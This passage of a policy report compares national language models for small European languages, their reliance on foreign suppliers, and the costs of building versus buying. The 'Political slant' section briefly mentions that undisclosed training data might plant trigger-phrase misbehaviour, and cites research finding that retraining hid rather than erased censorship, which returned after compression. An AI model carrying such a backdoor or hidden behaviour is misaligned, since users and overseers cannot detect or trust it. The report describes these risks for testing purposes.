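| School science (translated) | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.9 | 72.4 |
| Academic subjects (translated MMLU) | 59.9 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 69.3 |
| National school exams (original languages) | 66.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 71.2 |

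TildeOpen is best on the first two tests, which require good command of a language but little outside knowledge. Gemma 2 is best on the other three, which do require outside knowledge. A model can therefore write excellent Latvian, with a tenth as many mistakes as another model, and still score lower on tests of knowledge.

This fits the results of EstLLM, where further training on Estonian improved grammar much more than general knowledge. General knowledge can come from text in any language, and Google trained Gemma 2 27B on about 13 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as were used for TildeOpen. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because EuroLLM and ALIA were also trained on two to three times as much text as TildeOpen and did no better on the translated knowledge tests. Google may have chosen better text.

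The difference matters less for office work when the facts are in the prompt. After instruction tuning, TildeOpen would be a good starting point for a tool that summarizes Latvian documents or drafts letters from a case file. It would be a worse choice for answering pupils' questions about science.

### EuroLLM-22B and Apertus

EuroLLM-22B comes from a group of universities and companies led from Lisbon. The team trained it in three phases, arranged by the quality of the training text instead of by language. A program rated web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the team saved the highest-rated pages for last. The team has released the model, its web text, its instruction examples and its code.

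*EuroLLM-22B* compares the finished model with others on the EU's official languages. These are some of the results, with translation scored by COMET on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Test | EuroLLM-22B | Apertus 70B (first version) | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 65.6 | 61.7 | 75.8 | 80.6 |
| School mathematics | 77.8 | 73.6 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| Translation | 88.9 | 85.1 | 88.8 | 86.3 |

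EuroLLM translates as well as Gemma and better than Qwen, but it scores 10 points below Gemma and 15 below Qwen on academic subjects. Like TildeOpen, it is much more competitive in language than in knowledge.

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Its training text covers about 1,800 languages, far more than any other model discussed here. Version 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team continued training the smaller model from the first version on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger one on another 2 trillion. The new version can also process images and sound, and it can reason step by step before answering.

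CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents on its own machines, and that a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Both uses are probably mostly in Italian and German, so we can learn little from them about how well Apertus handles small languages.

In the Slovene test suite used for GaMS3, EuroLLM-22B and the first version of Apertus 8B had the worst average ranks of the ten models, 7.50 and 7.60. Vreš and colleagues were surprised that Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter model adapted mainly to Polish, reached 5.00, better than even Gemma 3 12B. Bielik's strong Mistral base and the relation between Polish and Slovene may have helped more than official support for Slovene.

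The ranking makes EuroLLM's Slovene look worse than it is. EuroLLM did better than Gemma 3 12B on three of the four tests that native speakers had corrected, and practically tied on the fourth. It lost most heavily in mathematics (51 per cent against 74) and on TruthfulQA, which counts twice in the ranking. In translation from English into Slovene, the smaller EuroLLM-9B scored 0.69 on COMET, ahead of Gemma 3 27B and just behind GaMS3. EuroLLM's main problem seems to be reasoning, which more Slovene text would not necessarily fix.

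A country can also adapt a shared model. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments with 2-billion-parameter models, starting from a multilingual model gave better results than training from scratch until training passed 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few small national languages have that much text.

The University of Tartu's team adapted the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model to Estonian. *EstLLM* (2026) reports that the adapted model has a rating of 1321 on a website where Estonian speakers compare models' answers, while the original has 1285. A 36-point lead means winning about 55 per cent of direct comparisons, but the margins of error are larger than the lead. Gemma 3 27B is well ahead of both, with 1413.

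### Languages without a state

Latgalian, spoken in eastern Latvia, is closely related to Latvian, and some people consider it a dialect. Tilde found 10 million tokens of it, perhaps 60 books' worth. Even with this text repeated in training, Latgalian makes up only about one in every 67,000 of TildeOpen's training tokens. OpenEuroLLM also lists Latgalian separately in Prelude's training mix.

No team could train a useful model on 10 million tokens alone. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, even endless repetition would make them worth no more than about 164 million unique tokens. Adding Latgalian to a shared model costs almost nothing, and the model can use what it has learned from Latvian. But it may also slip into Latvian when writing Latgalian, and Tilde's editors checked only Latvian and Estonian, not Latgalian.

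A project cannot solve this by simply showing the model more of the same text. One common way to favour small languages is temperature sampling, which gives each language a share proportional to

n^(1/τ),

where n is the amount of text and τ is a number above 1. Foroutan and colleagues used τ = 3.3. With Tilde's figures, English has 40 times as much text as Latvian but would get only about 3 times the share. It has 40,000 times as much as Latgalian but would get only 25 times the share. If English kept its 397 billion tokens, the model would have to read the same 60 books about 1,600 times. When Foroutan and colleagues applied this method to hundreds of languages, the others got slightly worse, which they blame on the poor quality of text in the smallest ones.

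Joint training can also harm the languages it is supposed to help. *MGhana-ST* (2026) tested speech translation for four Ghanaian language varieties, first with a separate model for each and then with one model for all. The scores for Ga and Twi hardly changed. Ewe's score fell from 15.5 to 8.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, and Fante's fell from 47.6 to 42.5. Ewe was the only one from its branch of the language family, and Fante had the least data, with 1.6 hours of speech. These systems learned from a few hours of recordings, so the result may not carry over to a large text model. But a language with few relatives and little data is in a similar position in both kinds of model.

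Luxembourgish should be an easier case, because it has a state and is close to German. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) treats it as a practical upper limit on what a small language can gain from larger ones. The paper concludes that, even for Luxembourgish, other languages help get work started but do not replace text and tests made for the language itself.

Political status only partly determines which languages a shared model supports. EuroLLM supports Catalan and Galician, which have the backing of regional governments, but not Basque, which also has that backing, or Luxembourgish, the national language of Luxembourg. The Sámi languages of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia are on neither EuroLLM's nor TildeOpen's list. Apertus probably includes at least Northern Sámi among its 1,800 languages, but it may not be able to write a usable letter in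 it.

The Sámi parliaments of Norway, Sweden and Finland publish documents that could supply text to any shared project. It would cost even less to have two fluent editors mark a few thousand words from each existing model, as in Tilde's study. Sámi institutions would then know whether any of the models was good enough to build on.

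## How far do national models depend on a few foreign suppliers?

Most national projects that name their base model started from one made by Meta, Google, Mistral or Alibaba. These companies cannot take back models that countries have already downloaded, but they can stop releasing new ones or attach stricter terms to them. Many projects also rely on foreign companies for processors, software, English text and example answers. A team that keeps its own training text and tests can move to another supplier, as Singapore's SEA-LION project has done several times. It is much harder to find out what a base model has learned from training data that its maker keeps secret.

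### Counting the base models

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. A project must meet three conditions to be included. A government must have supported it with money or something equivalent, such as supercomputer time, and documented that support. The project must have a national aim, which can be security, the economy or the language. It must also be substantial, which for a model with a published budget means at least 250,000 dollars of public money. The index starts in December 2022 and leaves out ordinary purchases of commercial AI services.

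The index covers all languages, including large languages such as Arabic, Indonesian and Spanish, so its totals are only a rough guide to models for small national languages. It probably misses some cheap adaptations, such as the Slovak version of Mistral.

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) breaks down the 50 model projects that Chavez and his two co-authors had found by January 2026. Of the 40 that disclosed their approach, 17 trained from scratch, 19 adapted an open-weight model and 4 did both. Some of the 23 projects that adapted a model used more than one, bringing the total to 36 uses. Mistral's models, for example, account for seven uses in six projects. The table compares these figures with the June 2026 figures in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* and *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

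| | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 139 | 184 |
| Model projects | 50 | About 63 |
| Trained from scratch | 17 projects, plus 4 that also adapted a model | 21 projects |
| Named a base model | 23 projects | 25 projects |
| Meta's Llama | 14 uses | 14 projects |
| Mistral | 7 uses | Joint second |
| Google's Gemma | 6 uses | Joint second |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 5 uses | Projects in five countries |
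| American share of base models | Nearly two thirds | Three fifths |

Llama probably gained no projects in that half-year, while Qwen gained at least one, in Egypt. Llama's earlier share of 39 per cent (14 of 36) and later share of 56 per cent (14 of 25) are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of uses and the second a share of projects.

The number of projects that train from scratch is also uncertain. CNAS puts their share at about 40 per cent, although 21 of 63 model projects is only a third. At least 17 projects disclose neither a base model nor training from scratch. Teams that train from scratch usually advertise it, so most of the 17 probably adapted somebody else's model too.

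Small countries mostly use the same suppliers. The Danish and Bulgarian projects in the index used Mistral's models, and Slovene teams have used Google's and Mistral's. The University of Tartu has adapted Llama and Switzerland's Apertus to Estonian.

### What a supplier can take back

Meta cannot switch off the University of Tartu's copy of Llama 3.1 or the Estonian model made from it. It can end the rights of a user who breaks the licence, but it cannot normally change the licence for a version it has already released.

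A foreign supplier controls whether it releases newer models and on what terms. No matter how good its Estonian training text is, a team that keeps adapting a base model from 2024 will eventually fall behind a team that starts from a newer one. The terms can also change between versions. Meta's terms for Llama 4 do not let companies based in the European Union use the model directly, because it processes images as well as text. Llama 3.1 had no such restriction. According to Chavez, adapted models generally keep the licence of their base model, so Meta's conditions can also bind an Estonian company that uses a model adapted from Llama.

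In 2026 both Meta and Alibaba changed their minds about openness. Meta released Muse Spark in the spring without the weights. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Chavez reports that the model's chemical and biological capabilities had crossed Meta's own "high risk" threshold before the company added safeguards. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

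On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The open model was already a version behind, and Meta is keeping a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). The new licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model free of charge, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A national project would have to check whether those terms cover the companies it hopes will use its model.

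Muse Spark Open is also a poor replacement for the smaller Llama models that many teams adapted. It has 816 billion parameters, although it uses only 42 billion for each token. Meta says two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it, but further training needs much more memory. Updating all of a model's parameters typically takes about 16 bytes for each one. For GaMS3, that was about 190 gigabytes, which would fit on three of the Leonardo supercomputer's 64-gigabyte processors. For Muse Spark Open, it would be about 13,000 gigabytes, or more than 200 processors, before counting the memory needed to process the text.

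Alibaba offered its largest Qwen models only as an online service from late 2025. In July 2026 it previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, points out that the announcement came days after President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai. Government policy may have influenced Alibaba, or the company may have been responding to its competitor Moonshot, which had announced a larger open model three days before the preview.

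The interruption probably had little effect on small countries, because Alibaba kept releasing smaller Qwen models, the ones national projects can afford to adapt. SEA-LION's version 4.5, for example, uses a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*.

The choice of large open models grew further late in the year. In late October Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese open models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Mistral's return matters for Europe because the last new project to adapt one of its models in Chavez's data, which run to the end of 2025,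 was Poland's PLLuM, announced in February 2025. But small countries most need somebody to keep releasing good models of 10 to 30 billion parameters.

### How SEA-LION changes suppliers

AI Singapore, a national programme, uses public money to develop SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Some of these languages, such as Indonesian and Vietnamese, have far more speakers than any small national language. But SEA-LION has changed base models more often than any European project, so it is the best example of what a change involves.

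| SEA-LION version | Base models |
|---|---|
| 3 | Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 |
| 4 | Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Switzerland's Apertus |
| 4.5 | Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 |
| 4.8 | Two Nvidia models |

The entries for versions 3 and 4 come from a list of models in *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), which introduces a set of Burmese tests. SEA-LION added Qwen and Apertus and continued to use Gemma, but the press focused mainly on Qwen. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented the change as a move from an American supplier to a Chinese one. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* counts variants built on four foundation models, including Llama.

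The team has had technical reasons for its choice of base models. In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, William Tjhi of AI Singapore says that Gemma's tokenizer suits the region's languages better than those of other models. For version 3, the team adapted two models of similar size and tested both on Southeast Asian languages. The Gemma version averaged 69 points and the Llama version 62, according to *SEA-LION* (2025). The team could measure this difference because it had more than one base model to adapt.

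Each time a project changes its base model, it has to repeat the adaptation. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival model, reports that the Gemma 3 version of SEA-LION had continual pretraining on about 500 billion tokens and the Qwen 3 version on about 100 billion. The two versions have 27 and 32 billion parameters, so this training took roughly 8 × 10²² and 2 × 10²² FLOP. GaMS3 took about 10²² FLOP. The project can reuse its text and tests, which take years to build up, but it can't recover the processor time.

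Switching to a new base model can also bring back an old problem. For example, the Nvidia models' tokenizer is inefficient for Khmer, Lao and Tamil. A team that changes supplier for political reasons may have to accept this kind of drawback.

Suppliers sometimes provide engineers as well as a model. Alibaba's cloud division gave technical support for training the Qwen version, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation, according to TechNode. The resulting model can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen Powers AI Singapore Latest LLM*. Such help makes the first version cheaper. But if the supplier's engineers do the difficult parts of the training, the national team learns less and will find the next change harder.

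### The other foreign parts of a Slovene model

The base model is only one of the foreign parts in GaMS3. The table lists the main ones and what would happen if each supplier stopped cooperating.

| What the Slovene team used | Supplier | If the supplier stopped cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Gemma 3) | Google | The team keeps its copy but gets no successor |
| English training text | Nvidia | The team keeps its copy, and other public collections exist |
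| 54,000 generated requests and answers | Google and OpenAI | Existing examples remain, but new ones need another model |
| Chat answers, later translated | Alibaba's Qwen, in an Nvidia dataset | Existing examples remain |
| Models that read scanned pages | Meta and others | The team keeps its copies |
| Software for pretraining (NeMo) | Nvidia | The team keeps its copy but must maintain it |
| Processors | Nvidia | Installed ones keep working until they wear out |
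| 40,000 GPU-hours of cloud time | Nvidia | Access ends immediately |

Most of these parts would still be usable after a dispute with the supplier, but the cloud time would not. Vreš and colleagues ran out of hours on Leonardo before they had finished the main stage of pretraining. They did a small part of the remaining work on the university's own machines. The rest, including the training on long documents and both rounds of instruction tuning, ran on 128 Nvidia processors in the cloud. Without Nvidia's offer, they would probably have had to apply for more public supercomputer time and wait.

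Nvidia gave this help under its Sovereign AI initiative, and the paper thanks ten of its employees by name. The company has a commercial reason to help. Sales connected with sovereign AI reportedly bring in about 30 billion dollars, or 14 per cent of its revenue, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). CNAS finds Nvidia's processors in 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in its index.

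A team that has written its training software for Nvidia's processors will find it expensive to switch to AMD or Intel, partly because, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, the move requires extensive rewriting of code. Training without Nvidia is possible, since Tilde trained TildeOpen on the AMD processors in the LUMI supercomputer. But AMD is also American, so using its processors protects a project from Nvidia's prices but not from the United States government. American export controls on Nvidia chips, for example, delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

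Training from scratch therefore removes the dependence on a base model but increases the need for processors. It may also leave other influences in place. Prelude 9B, for example, follows the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3. This is among the safest forms of dependence, because Alibaba has published the design and cannot take it back.

### The model that called itself Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen 3 wrote the answers that, once translated, led the Slovene model to call itself Qwen. It wrote them in English, as new answers to questions that real users had typed into a public chatbot website. Nvidia published the answers as a training dataset, and an earlier GaMS model, built from Google's Gemma 2, translated them into Slovene.

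Only 694 conversations, less than 1 per cent of the total, mentioned Qwen, and the team later replaced the answers in them. They were probably enough to affect how the model answered questions about its identity, because few other examples covered the subject.

The episode was harmless, and the team could find the cause by searching for one word. A few hundred answers that gave a one-sided account of a war or a border dispute would be much harder to find, because no single word identifies them. Those answers could still determine how the model responds on that subject if the rest of the data rarely mentioned it. A few hundred well-chosen examples may also be enough for a national project to correct a known fault.

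This kind of mixed ancestry is now common. According to Ferrari, the American company Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed that it trained its open model Inkling partly with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Ferrari complains that nobody keeps track of how models derive from one another. A ministry that chooses an American base model to avoid Chinese influence may therefore get some anyway.

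### Political slant

Google has not published the training data for Gemma 3, so the Slovene team cannot check which accounts of Yugoslav history the model learned from. It also cannot check whether the data included the questions on its tests, which would inflate the scores, or whether somebody planted text to make the model misbehave in response to a certain phrase. Having the model's 12 billion parameters does not help much, because nobody can tell from these numbers which texts produced them.

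A team can test the model's answers instead. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers. Ferrari reports that the center documented both censorship and security weaknesses. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own servers thus keeps its documents private but does not remove what the developer trained into the model. Testers can easily notice a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but they are much less likely to catch a slightly distorted account of the Soviet annexation of Latvia, particularly if it appears only in Latvian.

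The evidence on whether further training removes a slant comes from larger languages, mostly English. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues further trained older, much smaller models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire moved toward the slant of that text, but usually not far. If current models behave similarly, training on ordinary Slovene text would not reliably remove a slant, since most of that text is unrelated to the disputed subject.

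Training aimed at the censored topics themselves does more to remove censorship. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and reported that the new model, R1 1776, answered questions about them. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that compressing a 70-billion-parameter version could undo the effect. Attempts to bring out the censorship failed on the full-precision model, but the compressed one again gave refusals that matched the Chinese government's line.

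This suggests that the retraining partly hid the old behaviour instead of erasing it. The finding comes from only one model, but it matters for small countries because a hospital or town council with modest hardware will usually run a compressed model. A team should therefore repeat its political tests on the version that people will use. The Institute of the Estonian Language already ranks models on their resistance to propaganda. It could run the same test on a base model, the adapted model and a compressed copy to see whether the adaptation made any difference in Estonian.

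American and European developers also make choices that affect a model's politics, such as Tilde's filtering of Russian text. People can disagree with that decision only because Tilde described it, and they would have to guess what similar choices went into a base model like Gemma or Qwen.

### Dependence or diversification?

CNAS mainly sees dependence on foreign suppliers. More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in its index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud services usually fills it with American processors. However, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose slightly, from 31 per cent in the first version of the index to 37 per cent in the June figures.

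Meinhardt and colleagues also write that the largest American companies' sovereignty products "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. They are more positive about smaller companies around the world that build on foreign models and chips while keeping control of where the system runs and under whose law. They call this "strategic diversification". On this view, a government should seek several suppliers rather than self-sufficiency, and open-weight models are one of the best ways to do that, though running them at scale usually still takes foreign hardware.

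Both institutions have interests in this question. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, and one of the brief's authors advises Google. The brief's advice to accept some reliance on American suppliers suits those companies, although it also criticizes them at length. CNAS wants Washington to become other countries' preferred partner for sovereign AI, so it has reason to stress both those countries' reliance on American technology and their nervousness about it.

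There is better evidence that countries can diversify their suppliers of models than of hardware. SEA-LION has shown that a team can change its base model within about a year, and Estonian and Slovene researchers have each adapted models from at least two suppliers. Using two American suppliers gives only partial protection, since a single US government decision could stop both Google and Meta from releasing new weights. But countries can also start from Apertus, EuroLLM, TildeOpen or Prelude. These contain less knowledge than the best foreign models, but anyone can inspect at least part of the training data for most of them.

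No comparable alternative exists for processors. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China being independent of American technology in the near term. A small country cannot change that, but the machines it has already installed keep running, and it can split its work between Nvidia and AMD processors.

Preparing to change base models costs little by comparison. A team can store copies of several models and their licences, and keep its training text in the original form, not only as one model's tokens. It can also adapt a second model on a small scale while the first is still available.

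## Is it better to build a national model or to buy access?

For ordinary office work, a small country will usually do better to buy access to a commercial model than to build its own. The best commercial models improve every year without any local spending. They also tend to cost less than running a model on an office's own machine until the office processes roughly 100,000 pages a month or more. The main exceptions are confidential documents and work that must continue if a supplier cuts off access. An office can handle both by running any open model on its own machine, so a national model helps only if it does the job better than foreign models of similar size. Several governments have announced uses for their models, but few have published user numbers.

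### Between buying and building

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes seven ways for a government to get a language model. The table lists them roughly in order of increasing control.

| Way to get a model | What the government gains |
|---|---|
| Pay a company per token | The fastest start, with almost no hardware |
| Rent a private copy of a commercial model | A version that does not change unexpectedly, sometimes in a government-approved data centre |
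| Connect a bought model to the government's own documents | Answers based on local files, which stay in a government database |
| Host a company's model at home in a joint venture | Hardware and data within the country |
| License a company's base model and tune it | A model adapted to confidential data |
| Adapt an open model | Full control of the adapted parameters |
| Train from scratch | Control of everything, including the training text |

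SkillsFuture Singapore, a state training agency, uses the third method to analyse 30,000 customer cases every quarter. A program finds the relevant records in the agency's own database and gives them to a bought model along with the question. This requires well-organized records but not a national model.

Lu and colleagues suggest comparing the options on seven criteria:

- *sovereignty*: who can change the model's rules or price, or suspend the service;
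- *privacy, safety and security*: where the data goes and who can read it;
- *cost*: the initial expense, the running costs and the price of switching later;
- *economic development*: whether the money creates skilled work at home;
- *resources*: whether the country has the people, processors and electricity;
- *national fit*: how well the model handles the language, laws and customs;
- *change over time*: whether the answer will be different in a few years.

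The criteria favour different options for different tasks, so Lu and colleagues expect governments to use a mix of options. A ministry can pay per token to translate press releases, since they are meant to be public. For asylum files, privacy may rule out a foreign server, which would make an open model on the ministry's own machine the better choice. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires its agencies to use the national model.

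The researchers behind the framework call full pretraining extremely costly and advise governments with limited money or expertise to adapt an existing open model. Several of them helped to build SEA-LION or Apertus, so we might have expected them to favour building. They also warn governments to ask whether anyone will choose the national model over ChatGPT, and cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88 per cent of the market for business access to language models.

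Their main argument for starting early is "capability debt". A country that only buys for five years will have no team that has learned from its own failed training runs, and it can't quickly buy that experience. They therefore recommend modest early investments, such as small trial runs and national tests. The tests are the safest investment because a government also needs them to choose what to buy.

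Some of the advice is weaker. Lu and colleagues suggest budgeting for training from scratch by looking at the market value of companies that have built comparable models. That value mostly reflects the profits investors expect, so it would be little help to Latvia in estimating the cost of a model like TildeOpen. They also present New York City's legal chatbot, which cost over 600,000 dollars and gave unreliable advice, as a warning about building a model. But the chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, so the example shows that an application can be unreliable even when the city buys access to a strong model.

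### The case against building

Foreign models keep improving whether or not a small country spends anything. A national team starts from a base model that is some months old, then takes a year or more to collect text, train and test. The largest commercial suppliers often replace a model within a year, so when the national team finishes, users compare its model with whatever has come out since.

Portugal's Amália is a good recent example. Portuguese is a large language, but most of its speakers are Brazilian, and Portugal has only about ten million people. The prime minister announced a model for European Portuguese in November 2024, as Ledo recounts in *Amália*, an opinion piece in the magazine Sábado. The government released it on 1 July 2026. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024, according to its download page, amalia-llm's *AMALIA-9B-0626-SFT*, so it was two years out of date when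 it was released.

The team behind Amália built it from an existing European model, EuroLLM-9B, according to *AMALIA Technical Report* by Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026). The University of Minho, one of the partners, is wrong to describe it as "developed from scratch" in *Launch of AMALIA, the first large-scale LLM in European Portuguese*. The team changed the last phase of EuroLLM-9B's pretraining, adding 5.8 billion tokens from Portugal's web archive to about 100 billion tokens of other text, much of it code. It then applied instruction tuning and preference training.

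The table compares Amália with its base model and with two generations of Google's and Alibaba's open models, on three of the team's tests:

- *exams*: about 1,800 multiple-choice questions from Portuguese secondary-school exams;
- *word choice*: 70 sentences to complete with either a European or a Brazilian word, such as *comboios* or *trem* for trains;
- *writing*: 200 conversations in which the model had instructions to write European Portuguese, scored from 0 to 100.

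| Model | Exams | Word choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 55 | 59 | 71 |
| Amália 9B | 68 | 67 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71 | 34 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81 | 21 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 | 40 | 20 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 83 | 29 | 19 |

Amália scored 13 points higher than EuroLLM on the exams but still well below Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, which had been available since the spring of 2025. Gemma's score rose by 10 points between versions in about nine months, although the newer model is also larger. Qwen's rose by 9 points between versions. On general knowledge, Portugal therefore paid for roughly the same improvement that a free model gains with its next version.

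The other two columns show the limits of this argument. The newer versions of Gemma and Qwen chose the European Portuguese word no more often than the older ones, and perhaps less often. Qwen kept writing Brazilian Portuguese even when told not to. So a model can get much better at school subjects without getting any better at a smaller variety of a language.

But Gemma 3 came within 8 points of Amália with only an instruction in the prompt to use European Portuguese. The comparison also leaves out the best commercial models. The team used one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score the writing, and checked that its scores agreed with people's. Since Gemini can judge European Portuguese that well, it can probably write it too.

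Portugal first gave the project 5.5 million euros from the European Union's recovery fund. The government added 1.5 million when it released the model and another 1.8 million in September, according to Caçador (2026), in *Governo quer AMÁLIA a apoiar respostas no atendimento de serviços públicos*. The total is 8.8 million euros, and very little of it can have gone on the final training runs. The three stages reported by Simplício and colleagues add up to about 26,000 GPU-hours, which would cost around 52,000 euros at 2 euros per hour. The rest had to cover trial runs, data, tests, applications and, above all, people. The project involved at least 60 researchers, and Portugal can reuse their tests and instruction examples with a better base model.

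Switzerland's much larger project, Apertus, had a similar problem. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports an estimate by Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The people behind Apertus reply that they never meant to compete with ChatGPT. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), emphasizes that the project trains specialists, because few students elsewhere get to work on a modern model. Training specialists is a fair reason to fund a university project, but not a reason for a ministry to use the model.

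### What it takes to run a model

A model's parameters must fit into the memory of one or more graphics processors. The memory they need, in gigabytes, is

M = N · b / 8,

where N is the number of parameters in billions and b is the number of bits per parameter. Developers normally release models at 16 bits, so a 12-billion-parameter model needs 12 × 16 / 8 = 24 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter one needs 140.

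| Model | At 16 bits | Compressed to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Amália (9 billion) | 18 GB | 4.5 GB |
| GaMS3 (12 billion) | 24 GB | 6 GB |
| Apertus, larger version (70 billion) | 140 GB | 35 GB |

The machine also needs memory for the text that the model is working on. For every token, Llama 3.1 70B stores two rows of 1,024 numbers in each of its 80 layers. At two bytes per number, that is

2 × 1,024 × 80 × 2 ≈ 330,000 bytes.

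Ten officials who each give it a document of 8,000 tokens would therefore take up another 26 gigabytes.

A ministry, hospital or university department can run a 12-billion-parameter model on a workstation with one 32- or 48-gigabyte graphics card. The 70-billion-parameter model needs a server with at least two 80-gigabyte graphics cards, or three if many people use it at once. A national tax office or a large hospital could manage that. A small town usually has nobody to maintain such a server, so it would need a shared service from a state computing centre.

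Compression lets the larger model run on a single 48-gigabyte card, but it can reduce accuracy, as the Baltic tests of Llama showed. Lu and colleagues report that SEA-LION's developers instead cut their next model to 27 billion parameters after hearing that users in Southeast Asia could not afford to run the 70-billion-parameter version.

### When owning becomes cheaper

Suppose a ministry translates 100,000 pages a month, and each page takes 1,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. If a company charges p₁ dollars per million tokens read and p₂ per million written, a page costs

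c = (p₁ + p₂) / 1,000 dollars.

In 2025 Google's list prices for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 0.30 and 2.50 dollars, so a page cost 0.28 cents and the month's work 280 dollars. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a reasonable comparison for GaMS3 because it translated into Slovene slightly better. OpenAI's prices for GPT-5 were 1.25 and 10 dollars, or about 1,125 dollars for the month, plus a charge for any reasoning the model does before it answers. Both companies have since released newer models at other prices, which readers can put into the formula.

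A machine costs about the same no matter how much the ministry uses it. If a workstation costs 10,000 dollars and lasts four years, that is 208 dollars a month. If it draws 600 watts around the clock at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds 88 dollars. A tenth of the time of a technician who earns 80,000 dollars a year adds 667 dollars. The total is about 960 dollars a month, most of it for the technician.

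With a fixed monthly cost F, owning becomes cheaper above

V = F / c pages a month.

The table applies this to three machines. The server is assumed to cost $80,000 and draw 2 kilowatts. The rented processor costs $2.90 an hour, the rate Vergnes paid for his training run.

| Machine | Cost per month | Break-even at Gemini 2.5 Flash's price | Break-even at GPT-5's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own workstation, 12-billion-parameter model | $960 | 340,000 pages | 85,000 pages |
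| Own server, 70-billion-parameter model | $2,600 | 930,000 pages | 230,000 pages |
| One rented processor, 12-billion-parameter model | $2,800 | 1,000,000 pages | 250,000 pages |

At 100,000 pages a month, the workstation costs more than three times as much as the cheaper service and slightly less than the more expensive one. If the ministry already employs a technician with time to spare, the workstation's break-even point falls to about 105,000 pages a month against the cheaper service and 26,000 against the more expensive one. Break-even points double if the work can wait until the next day, because Google and OpenAI both charge half price for such jobs.

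The workstation could keep up with these volumes only by working on several pages at once. To write one token, its processor has to read all 24 gigabytes of the model's parameters, so a processor that reads 1,000 gigabytes per second can write at most about 42 tokens per second. At that rate a page takes 24 seconds, and the machine would finish 108,000 pages a month running day and night. But each reading of the parameters can serve many pages, so working on ten at once gives the machine several times that capacity. Commercial suppliers fill their processors this way with requests from all over the world, while a ministry's machine stands idle most nights, which helps to explain the suppliers' low prices.

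Few offices handle 100,000 pages of text a month. SkillsFuture Singapore, with 30,000 cases per quarter, would reach that volume only if its cases averaged ten pages. At smaller volumes neither the service nor the workstation costs much more than 1,000 dollars a month, so cost should hardly affect the decision.

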